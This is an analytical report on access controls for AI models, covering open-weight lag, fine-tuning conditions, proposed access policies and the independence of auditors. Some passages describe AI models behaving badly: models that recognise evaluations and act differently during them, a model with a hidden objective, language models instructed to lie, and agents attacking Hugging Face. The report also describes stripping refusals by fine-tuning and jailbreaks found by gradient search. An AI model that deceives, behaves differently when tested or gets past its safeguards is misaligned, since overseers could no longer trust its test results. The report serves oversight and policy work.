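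Product makers take on the most additional work. A tutoring company that builds on gpt-oss has to supply its own filters and monitoring, and the model follows the company's instructions less reliably. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss-120b kept such instructions secret from users 83% of the time, compared with 99% for o4-mini. The company can fine-tune the model to improve this, but nobody checks whether the fine-tuning works.

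### How open models limit restrictions on closed ones

A restriction on a closed model works only until people can download a comparable model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. If that lag held, a company that restricted a new model in April would keep people it hadn't approved from getting similar general abilities until about August.

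The lag is different for particular abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short security tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it used fewer simulations. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several other estimates:

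| What the tests measured | Source and date | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Epoch AI, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General ability | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, models from January to September 2025 | AISI, July 2026 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cybersecurity, two models from 2026 | AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | Epoch AI, September 2026 | About 7 months |
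| Cybersecurity | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The two organisations use different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap in cybersecurity widened again after July. The lag also describes how long open models took to catch up in the past, and AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether they will repeat the unusually large jump that Claude Mythos Preview made in April 2026. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

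A lag of a few months can still be useful. AISI describes it as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. This is a good argument for schemes such as Project Glasswing, as long as the approved organisations use the time well, but a much weaker one for keeping the same restriction once comparable weights are available.

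Open models already make some attacks cheaper. Software makers sometimes publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Because GLM-5.3 is an open model, restricting closed models would not have prevented this.

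Conditions on fine-tuning have the same limit. Someone who wants a model without refusals can download an open-weight model and retrain it, so screening fine-tuning jobs on a hosted service denies that person only the abilities the closed model has beyond the open one. Screening and testing can still help honest customers avoid weakening a model's safeguards by accident.

Defenders benefit from open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can then stop millions more. A critic quoted in the article calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics within a week, which a hospital can't do. The White House's voluntary framework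 reportedly doesn't cover open models so far, so a developer could publish the weights of a model whose cyber abilities would put a closed model under review.

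## Responsible Access Policies: a proposal for written conditions

OpenAI widened access to GPT-3 without first stating what evidence it needed to see. Meta's chief executive said the company would not publish a model's weights if some qualitative change in the model's abilities made release feel irresponsible, but Meta didn't explain how it would judge this. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, cite that statement as an example of how opaque such decisions are.

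Under the proposal, each developer would publish a Responsible Access Policy explaining how it decides which groups get which access modes and what would lead it to extend or withdraw access. The policy would be part of the developer's safety framework, which ties a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs.

### What a policy would contain

The developer would test a model under each access mode it might offer, because a model that refuses to help with a virus in a chat window may help once fine-tuned. Kembery and Reed give priority to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and models that can copy themselves and operate on their own. They also want tests for more common harms, such as disinformation and sexual images made without consent. Results can go out of date even if the model stays the same, because better artificial training data, for example, might make fine-tuning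 more powerful.

The developer would also describe each group of users by its goals, skill, time and resources. Kembery and colleagues suggest measuring how much more an expert gets out of a model than a novice does. The developer would have to repeat these comparisons as tools that make prompting easier spread online. Kembery and Reed expect malicious users to be the hardest group to describe and want developers to get help from governments.

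The policy would then commit the developer in advance not to open any access mode without a clear argument that doing so was safe. The policy would also state how large a test result has to be to matter, how a decision would affect each group, and who is accountable for the decision. Kembery and Reed call extending access "roll-forward" and withdrawing it "roll-back", and want the developer to keep reviewing both kinds of decision.

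The proposal includes an Access Assessment Matrix to make the decisions easy to read. Its rows are four groups: governments and their safety institutes, trusted auditors and partners, the research community, and the public. Its columns are a chat interface, an API for prompting, an API for fine-tuning, and downloadable weights. The developer rates each combination by whether the evidence suggests that access would be safe and beneficial, that the risks might outweigh the benefits, or that more research is needed.

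The example matrix has no column for building products or for reading a hosted model's internals, so a tutoring company would share a column with a lone researcher. A developer that adopted the matrix would need to add both columns.

Kembery and Reed recommend publishing the policy at several levels of detail. Staff would get a long version, the public a medium-length summary, and government officials a short memo on the most important issues. For a major decision, such as offering fine-tuning to everyone, the developer would also report the tests it ran and the circumstances in which it would reverse the decision.

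### A worked entry: fine-tuning for vetted researchers

Kembery and Reed don't fill in the conditions for any combination. The following invented entry shows what a developer might write for researchers who want to fine-tune a hosted model.

| Question | Hypothetical condition |
|---|---|
| Who qualifies? | Researchers at a recognised institution with a named project, after an outside firm has checked their identity |
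| What may they do? | Fine-tune the model on up to 10,000 examples and prompt the result, all on the developer's servers |
| What evidence opens access? | The developer's testers try to make the model dangerous within the same limits. Fine-tuning must raise its score on a test of hazardous biology by less than five percentage points over the best score from prompting |
| What closes access for one research group? | The group shares its account or trains a model for something outside its project |
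| What closes access for everyone? | New tests show a rise of five points or more |
| Who decides? | A named committee opens access. The head of safety can suspend it alone, but only the committee can restore it |

It makes sense to let one person suspend access but not restore it, because suspending it by mistake delays some research, while restoring it by mistake could help someone make a weapon.

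Because the evidence condition requires the developer to show that the rise in score is below five points, a measured rise of less than five points may not be enough. Suppose the biology test has 500 questions, and the model scores 50% with prompting and 53% after fine-tuning. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500 + 0.53 × 0.47 / 500), or about 3.2 percentage points. The upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is then 3 + 1.645 × 3.2, or about 8 points, so access stays closed. With 5,000 questions and the same scores, the standard error falls to 1 point and the upper limit to about 4.6, so access opens.

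The developer might instead have promised only to keep access closed if fine-tuning caused a statistically significant rise. A rise of 3 points is not significant with 500 questions but is with 5,000, so access would open after the smaller test and stay closed after the larger one, reversing both decisions. The developer could also make the condition easier to meet by asking fewer questions. Kembery and Reed want developers to define significance levels in advance. They also want a clear safety argument before access opens, which fits the first version much better.

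Kembery and Reed suggest a trial in a secure, closely monitored API when the evidence is unclear. A developer that couldn't write 5,000 good questions, for example, might admit 20 research groups for six months and read every training file before deciding whether to admit more.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish safety frameworks that mention access, but neither has published anything as specific as the entry above. The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, with version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

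| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Does it commit to testing models as customers fine-tune them? | No specific commitment | Sometimes: "enabling finetuning" can trigger a new assessment |
| Does it define a trusted user? | No: it promises "access controls for trusted users" without criteria | Partly: it gives examples such as "KYC and identity verification" |
| Does it commit to withdrawing an access mode? | No, though it would delay deployment in some circumstances | No, though it lists "potential permanent bans" for users who break its rules |

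OpenAI comes closer to testing each access mode. It reassesses a model when offering fine-tuning or releasing weights makes its earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable", and its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, settles doubtful cases. It also says its tests should reflect the access people will have, for instance by fine-tuning a model whose weights it plans to release, as it did with gpt-oss. However, when OpenAI fine-tunes a model below its High threshold, a footnote exempts most of the resulting models unless OpenAI has reason to expect a significant increase in capability. OpenAI doesn't explain whether this covers models that customers fine-tune.

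"KYC" stands for "know your customer", the identity checks that banks carry out. OpenAI lists these checks under "Trust-based Access", along with trusted customer relationships and measures to stop banned users from returning. It also includes fine-tuning and the release of weights among the kinds of access it might vary between users, which is the basic idea of the matrix. But it offers all of these only as illustrations. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI gives no level of assurance for its safeguards, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

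Anthropic was more specific about trusted users in October 2024. Its plan, which it still hosts (Anthropic, 2026), was to vet partners for their overall trustworthiness and how beneficial their project was. Kembery and Reed found this encouraging, but Anthropic called the plan non-binding, and neither criterion appears in its July 2026 policy.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a more precise definition of a trusted user, based on credentials that an outside company has verified. A classifier would sort the model's answers by subject. Before showing a user an answer about advanced virology, the system would check that the user had a work email address from a suitable institution and that an authorised representative had confirmed the affiliation. The developer would publish the requirements so that people could get the credentials in advance. Wybitul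 accepts that such checks reduce privacy and make access less equal. They would exclude a capable researcher without an institution but admit a dishonest employee of a good laboratory.

If safeguards seem to be failing, OpenAI promises to "review the sufficiency of our safeguards". A review could lead it to close a fine-tuning service, but customers can't know which findings would lead to closure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a stricter process for new models, with one safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before outsiders can use it. This resembles roll-forward, but it treats all outside use as one stage, whether people chat with the model or fine-tune it.

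Kembery and Reed also looked at Google DeepMind's framework as it stood in 2024. They found no procedure for deciding how and to whom to release a model, and no account of how a model's risk category might depend on the access mode.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

A published condition is less useful if the developer can drop it when it becomes inconvenient. Until February 2026, Anthropic had one of the firmest conditions in the industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the commitment required Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

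Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It also publishes safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". Every three to six months, it publishes a report on the risks of its models and whether the benefits justify those risks.

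The new policy requires Anthropic to delay a model in only two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, but only for as long as it believed it had a significant lead. In the second, all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, and Anthropic would wait until its own were at least as good. Anthropic can also pause at other times and says it would strongly consider doing so.

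Anthropic's main reason is that one company can't control the total risk from AI. If it stopped while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would determine the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It says this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for. It also found that listing controls for future models was too rigid, so it now asks what argument a developer should be able to make for a model's safety.

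This is a reasonable argument against promising to stop developing models, but a much weaker one against conditions on access. A company that refuses to offer fine-tuning loses some customers, but it can keep training models and doing safety research. Anthropic itself still makes some promises about access regardless of what others do. It says it will maintain or improve its current protections against chemical and biological misuse, including the filters on its public models and the controls on who can bypass them.

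The rewrite also shows how little a developer's own policy binds it. Anthropic could remove its central pledge through the same process it uses for other changes. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose a revision, and the board approves it after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning.

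Anthropic had published nine versions of the policy by July 2026, five of them that year. Some changes made Anthropic more accountable. In April 2026, for example, it gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. Other changes relaxed a requirement that had proved difficult. In 2024, Anthropic admitted finishing a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and extended the interval to six months. It said the old deadline led to rushed, lower-quality testing, which is plausible, but a customer or regulator relying on tests every three months had no say in the change.

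OpenAI wrote its main exception in advance. If a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards. It must first judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor. This is better than an unexpected rewrite because outsiders can at least compare what OpenAI does with what it said, but OpenAI still judges the risk itself.

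OpenAI's timetable has also slipped. In 2025, it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was still rewriting it, when Astra might already have reached that level in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. The announcement described safeguards for Critical capabilities, so OpenAI had some standard for the release. But it was still deciding on that standard when it already had a model to apply it to, which is when the pressure to choose a convenient one is greatest.

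### Can developers set conditions on thin evidence?

Kembery and Reed concede that there is little evidence of how much risk each access mode adds. For example, a five-point rise on a biology test doesn't show how many more people could make a weapon. Anthropic's experience suggests the problem is serious. In February 2026, it reported that ruling out that its models had reached its threshold for automated AI research was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. It has revised that threshold's definition twice since the February rewrite.

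Conditions on access should be somewhat easier to set, because a developer can compare the same model before and after fine-tuning, as the unlearning experiments did, instead of estimating how fast AI research would have gone without AI. Choosing five points over three or ten would still be a judgement. Kembery and Reed propose admitting uncertainty, running monitored trials, and being especially careful with access that a developer can't take back.

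### What happens to people who lose access

Withdrawing access can hurt people who did nothing wrong. For example, a clinic might spend a year building a service on a fine-tuned model before the developer closes fine-tuning because someone else found a dangerous use for it. Kembery and Reed acknowledge this and suggest that developers look for ways to reduce the burden. Kembery and colleagues go further and ask governments to consider how to help people who lose access.

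Published conditions could also protect customers. OpenAI's decision to wind down its fine-tuning service shows that customers can lose access for commercial reasons, not just safety ones. A developer could promise a year's notice for commercial closures and reserve immediate suspension for the dangers listed in its policy. The clinic would still bear some risk, but it would know what could end its service at once and could keep a simpler system as a backup.

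### Can people game published criteria?

Applicants who know the criteria can tailor their applications, for example by describing an attack as defensive work. Criteria based on facts an outsider can verify are harder to fake, which is a strength of Wybitul's scheme. A developer could also publish who qualifies while keeping its test questions secret, as the NSA could with its cyber tests.

Developers can also game the criteria, for example by choosing a small test or calling a commercial partner a "research organisation". Kembery and Reed want definitions precise enough to close such loopholes and to let outside watchdogs see when a developer breaks its own policy. This makes publication more important, because a developer can exploit a vague or secret definition without anyone noticing.

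### Who should decide?

At both companies, senior executives make most of the final decisions. OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of its Safety Advisory Group, and the chief executive or a delegate can act without the group, although the board can reverse a decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk report justifies going ahead. The board and the Trust must also approve the report if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

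Kembery and Reed leave decisions about access to developers but doubt that developers' incentives favour caution, since broader access can bring in more paying customers. They also warn that a badly applied policy could fail to make access safer while making governments less willing to pass laws. Kembery and colleagues wanted companies to publish, within 12 months, their criteria for extending, withdrawing and refusing access. They also wanted governments to consider making good practice a legal requirement later.

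A neutral third party could judge whether a developer had met its conditions without worrying about lost sales. Anthropic now argues that outside bodies should ideally decide which developers must justify the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough. For the short term, it suggests voluntary review by auditors or standards organisations, but developers could replace auditors they had chosen or withdraw from the review.

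OpenAI also wants common rules. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that it called on developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before crossing each new capability threshold, so that cautious companies don't lose out commercially. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pledge. If both companies mean what they say, a rule that applied to all their competitors would remove their main objection to binding themselves.

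Only a regulator could impose such a rule on a company that didn't want it. Laws have already made parts of the voluntary frameworks compulsory. In May 2026, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* designed to meet the requirements of California's law on advanced AI and the EU Code of Practice. But OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires, and the company can revise those practices as it likes. Regulators can also make poor decisions, as when US officials helped choose the first users of GPT-5.6 Sol without published criteria.

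Developers and an independent body should probably divide the work. Developers know their models well enough to draft the conditions and run most of the tests, while the independent body could approve any change that loosens a condition. A regulator could require a waiting period, such as 60 days, before that change took effect. Researchers could use the time to test a new fine-tuning limit and report problems before customers got access. In an emergency, a developer could still tighten a condition the same day.

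## Checking whether access conditions are met

An independent body can enforce an access condition only if someone can check whether the developer has met it. How hard this is depends on the proof required. Some conditions need only a document, while others need a test, continuing inspection or a judgement.

### Four kinds of proof

Suppose a developer promises to open fine-tuning only once it has a procedure for shutting the service down in an emergency. A document can prove that the procedure exists, but not that the engineers on weekend duty know they are allowed to use it. To find out whether the procedure works, an auditor would have to interview staff, read records of past decisions or watch a drill. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a short audit can miss gaps between a company's documents and its practices.

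Some documents aren't public. In August 2026, the Trump administration told a handful of technology companies that it would not publish its framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. So outsiders can't check whether a model met the framework's terms.

A promise that a model's refusals will survive fine-tuning needs to be tested. The developer might fine-tune the model on a few thousand customer-service conversations, find that it still refuses to help with poisons, and record a pass. The report would be truthful but the test too easy, because a customer might still remove the refusals by fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, as researchers did with GPT-3.5. A company can also design a product to pass the test. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy,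 2026) gives the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them.

Other conditions have to hold every day, such as a promise to monitor all use of fine-tuned models. The monitoring software might catch every suspicious request an auditor sends during an inspection, but a month later an engineer might make the alerts less sensitive to reduce false alarms. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". The company might also have a custom version of the model running in a customer's own data centre, where the software doesn't operate. If the auditor checks the most visible system and misses this riskier one, Brundage and colleagues call it "portfolio blindness". The security of a model's weights also needs continuing inspection, since a company can protect its public API well but leave its internal storage exposed.

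Conditions that depend on judgement are the hardest to check. A developer might promise to publish a model's weights only when society is prepared for the model's cyber abilities. It could point to 300 organisations that had joined its security programme, get approval from a panel it had appointed, and declare the condition met, even though thousands of small hospitals still ran software with known flaws.

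No measurement can determine how much preparation is enough. The developer could choose a measurable substitute, such as 90% of hospitals installing urgent security fixes within two weeks, but hospitals could meet that target while water companies remained unprepared. Outsiders can at least check how the panel reached its judgement, including who chose its members, what evidence they saw and whether they could publish a dissent.

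### How much a clean test result proves

Tests seem more objective than judgements, but even a perfect result supports only a limited claim. Let *p* be the probability that a model gives a dangerous answer in any one trial, and suppose the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

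(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The evaluator needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to support the claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one trial fails, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, and the same claim requires about 47,000 trials. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a service that received a million risky requests a day would give about 100 dangerous answers a day.

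Software can send 30,000 prompts overnight, but a person who spent a minute checking each answer would need 500 hours. The trials also have to be independent, because an evaluator who rewords 300 questions 100 times each learns much less than one who asks 30,000 different questions. For a claim about fine-tuning in general, each trial has to be a separate fine-tuning job, because sending 30,000 prompts to one fine-tuned model shows little about how the next customer's data will change a model.

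The bound also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, and attackers don't choose requests at random. Suppose one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards. An evaluator who tried 30,000 random prompts would have about a 97% chance of finding none that work. An attacker who found one, by searching with gradients or reading an online forum, could keep using it. To test against attackers, a developer can pay skilled people to search for failures and report how long they took. Their times give some idea of the effort an attack needs, but a more skilled team might be faster.

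A clean result applies only to the version the evaluator tested. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that providers can update models without telling anyone, and they list proving which version was running as an unsolved problem. Configuration drift can also make a result out of date, even if the weights stay the same.

For these reasons, Vadlamani and colleagues want auditors to keep checking a system after its release and estimating the risk that it breaks a stated limit. Auditors would first have to agree on the limit. The news organisation ProPublica and the maker of COMPAS, a tool US courts used to predict reoffending, disagreed about whether the tool was fair because they defined fairness differently. Safety is even less well defined, and Vadlamani and colleagues write that much research assumes "we know unsafe behavior when we see it".

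The calculation also fails if the model can recognise a test and behaves differently during it. All 30,000 trials could be clean even if the model often failed in ordinary use. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites 2025 research which found that language models often recognise evaluations. More trials of the same kind wouldn't help, so evaluators would need tests that look like real use, or evidence from the model's internals.

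### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies. At the higher levels, an audit covers the whole company, including the models it uses only internally, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. By comparison, Charnock and colleagues' three access levels describe what an evaluator of one model receives.

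| Level | Time and estimated cost | Access | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Prompting several versions of the model, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, detailed safety documents and staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
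| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, plus training data, internal safety discussions and all relevant staff | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

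An auditor at AAL-1 could confirm that the emergency procedure for fine-tuning exists. At AAL-2, the auditor could also check decision records to see whether staff followed it, and rerun some of the company's safety tests. Brundage and colleagues give an example for AAL-4 in which the auditor can confirm that a company obeys agreed limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even if the company tries to cheat.

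The paper recommends AAL-1 for all developers of frontier models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level in use. The paper estimates that AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. Nobody had done an audit at the top two levels, so the table's entries for those levels are predictions. Many of the paper's contributors also work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for audits.

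Under the proposal, auditors would check each part of a changing system as often as that part is likely to change. They might review a company's management once or twice a year, examine each major release, and monitor the API continuously with software. Findings would expire when their assumptions no longer held. An approval for fine-tuning, for example, could lapse whenever the developer changed the base model.

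### What more access gives an auditor

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an audit improves with more access to a model's internals, more queries or more computing power. They trained small neural networks as auditors, gave them different combinations of these resources, and compared the results on three tasks.

In one task, the auditor estimated how differently a simple classifier treated two groups of people, on an unfairness scale from 0 to 1. A larger auditing network reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. With a reasonably large network, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the unfairness is a difference between two averages of the classifier's outputs, and the auditor can already see those outputs.

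The auditor's level of access mattered much more when the developer might be faking the evidence. The developer sometimes responded to the auditor's query with the model's answer to a different query. Goyal and colleagues measured how often the auditor would rate a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer, so guessing scores 0.5. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5 however many queries it sent. On average, seeing the classifier's raw score added 0.08, its last hidden layer another 0.06 and its first hidden layer 0.05. An auditor that sees only final answers may therefore have to trust that the developer hasn't faked them.

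The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models were told either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about simple statements. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers reached 0.90 on the same kind of score. With access to one hidden layer, an auditor reached 0.92 using only 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. Access to more layers hardly raised the score.

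These lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't seen in training. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, in which a model changes its answer when the user's question involves harm, detectors for two of the models did no better than guessing. Training on more data usually made the detectors slightly worse at catching new kinds of lies. A developer could therefore meet a condition such as "our lie detector finds no deception" with a detector that recognises only one kind of lie.

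The study doesn't establish the minimum access an auditor needs. A better method might achieve more with the same resources. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers, and none tested whether refusals survive fine-tuning. The study is useful for negotiating access, because an auditor who can't get access to a model's internals may be able to ask for more queries instead. That could work well for a fairness audit but not for detecting faked answers.

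Goyal and colleagues needed full access to the models to measure these trade-offs. Outsiders would need the same access to repeat the study on a closed model, so they would have to argue successfully for full access before they could measure how much access they needed.

### Auditors depend on the companies they audit

Checking access conditions involves the same circular problem, because outside evaluators need deep access before anyone outside the company has confirmed that deep access is safe. For example, to confirm that a developer can safely let customers fine-tune a model, evaluators have to fine-tune it themselves, preferably without the usual filters.

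Supervised site visits and, eventually, secure enclaves could deal with the technical side of this problem. Making the evaluators independent is harder, because the developer usually decides what access they get, often pays them, and may control what they publish. Decisions about access can determine what evaluators find. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to the API did not.

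The investigation of July's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how much an evaluator can depend on a company's cooperation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external inquiry consisted of three researchers working at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. California's law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because the law covers a narrow set of incidents and excludes what a model does during an evaluation.

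METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, had first planned to spend two days at OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third and last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But a company can influence a report without asking for changes. The two groups said that worry about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted theirs.

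Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. From AAL-3 upwards, somebody other than the audited company would pay for the audit. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would count the refusal against it, as financial auditors already do. Brundage and colleagues also want an oversight body, similar to the one that supervises auditors of public companies in the United States, with the power to withdraw auditors' accreditation.

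### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would offer similar access. Embedded evaluators can watch a model during training, follow decisions about its release, and ask employees whether they follow the written procedure. This makes them better suited than occasional visitors to checking conditions that need continuing inspection.

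Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The estimated price of an AAL-3 audit looks small compared with that investment, so trained staff and access may be harder to secure than money.

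Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work directly, though it said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* also reported on a public letter in which AI researchers call for independent evaluators that have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies and receive no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that make the models. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Accenture will do similar work for other AI developers, which would make it less dependent on Anthropic but give it more client relationships to protect.

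The companies and their evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were worried about losing trade secrets to competitors. One person said Anthropic's position appeared to have changed by 8 October.

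Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over whole reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose any major redactions. Readers would then know that something important was missing, but not whether it was a trade secret, evidence of a serious risk, or both.

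The companies also discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators at work. This might prevent theft, but it could also reveal the tests to the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend environments where the company can't observe the tests. Another idea was to stop evaluators from working inside two companies at once, which would protect secrets but require a larger number of qualified people.

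On 15 October, Anthropic announced better terms for METR. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish assessments without prior approval, but Anthropic can require limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of a model's architecture.

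METR was expected to use its own funding and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, which removes two of the usual sources of dependence. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Anthropic also still decides which evaluators get access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the things evaluators need, and names SecureBio as another evaluator. Publishing reports by evaluators it had criticised or turned down would be a much better test of Anthropic's commitment than choosing good evaluators.

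Embedded evaluators can't replace people outside the company. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few evaluators with deep access with a larger number who have less access but more independence. The two groups could check each other. For instance, METR might confirm that customers use the same version Anthropic tested, and university researchers could then test the public version and publish their results without anyone's permission.

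### State law, federal bills and a voluntary accord

Embedded evaluators depend on promises that a company can withdraw. The main alternatives in the United States range from a state law to a one-page agreement:

| Remedy | What it offers | Legal force | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's audit law | Independent audits of frontier developers | State law | Passed, but a federal law could override it |
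| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Annual audits, and licensed verifiers for the very largest developers | Would be federal law | In a House committee |
| Embedded evaluators | Continuing access from inside the company | Voluntary | METR is working at Anthropic; OpenAI has pledged similar access |
| White House accord | A promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators | Voluntary | Signed in September |

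Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led work on the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with five original co-sponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework and undergo annual independent audits of whether they followed it, so a developer could pass by following a weak framework.

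The bill deals with this problem only for the largest developers. According to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, these are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. They would have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether their framework, if followed, would keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, including the risk from models used only inside the company. Developers now mostly make this kind of judgement themselves.

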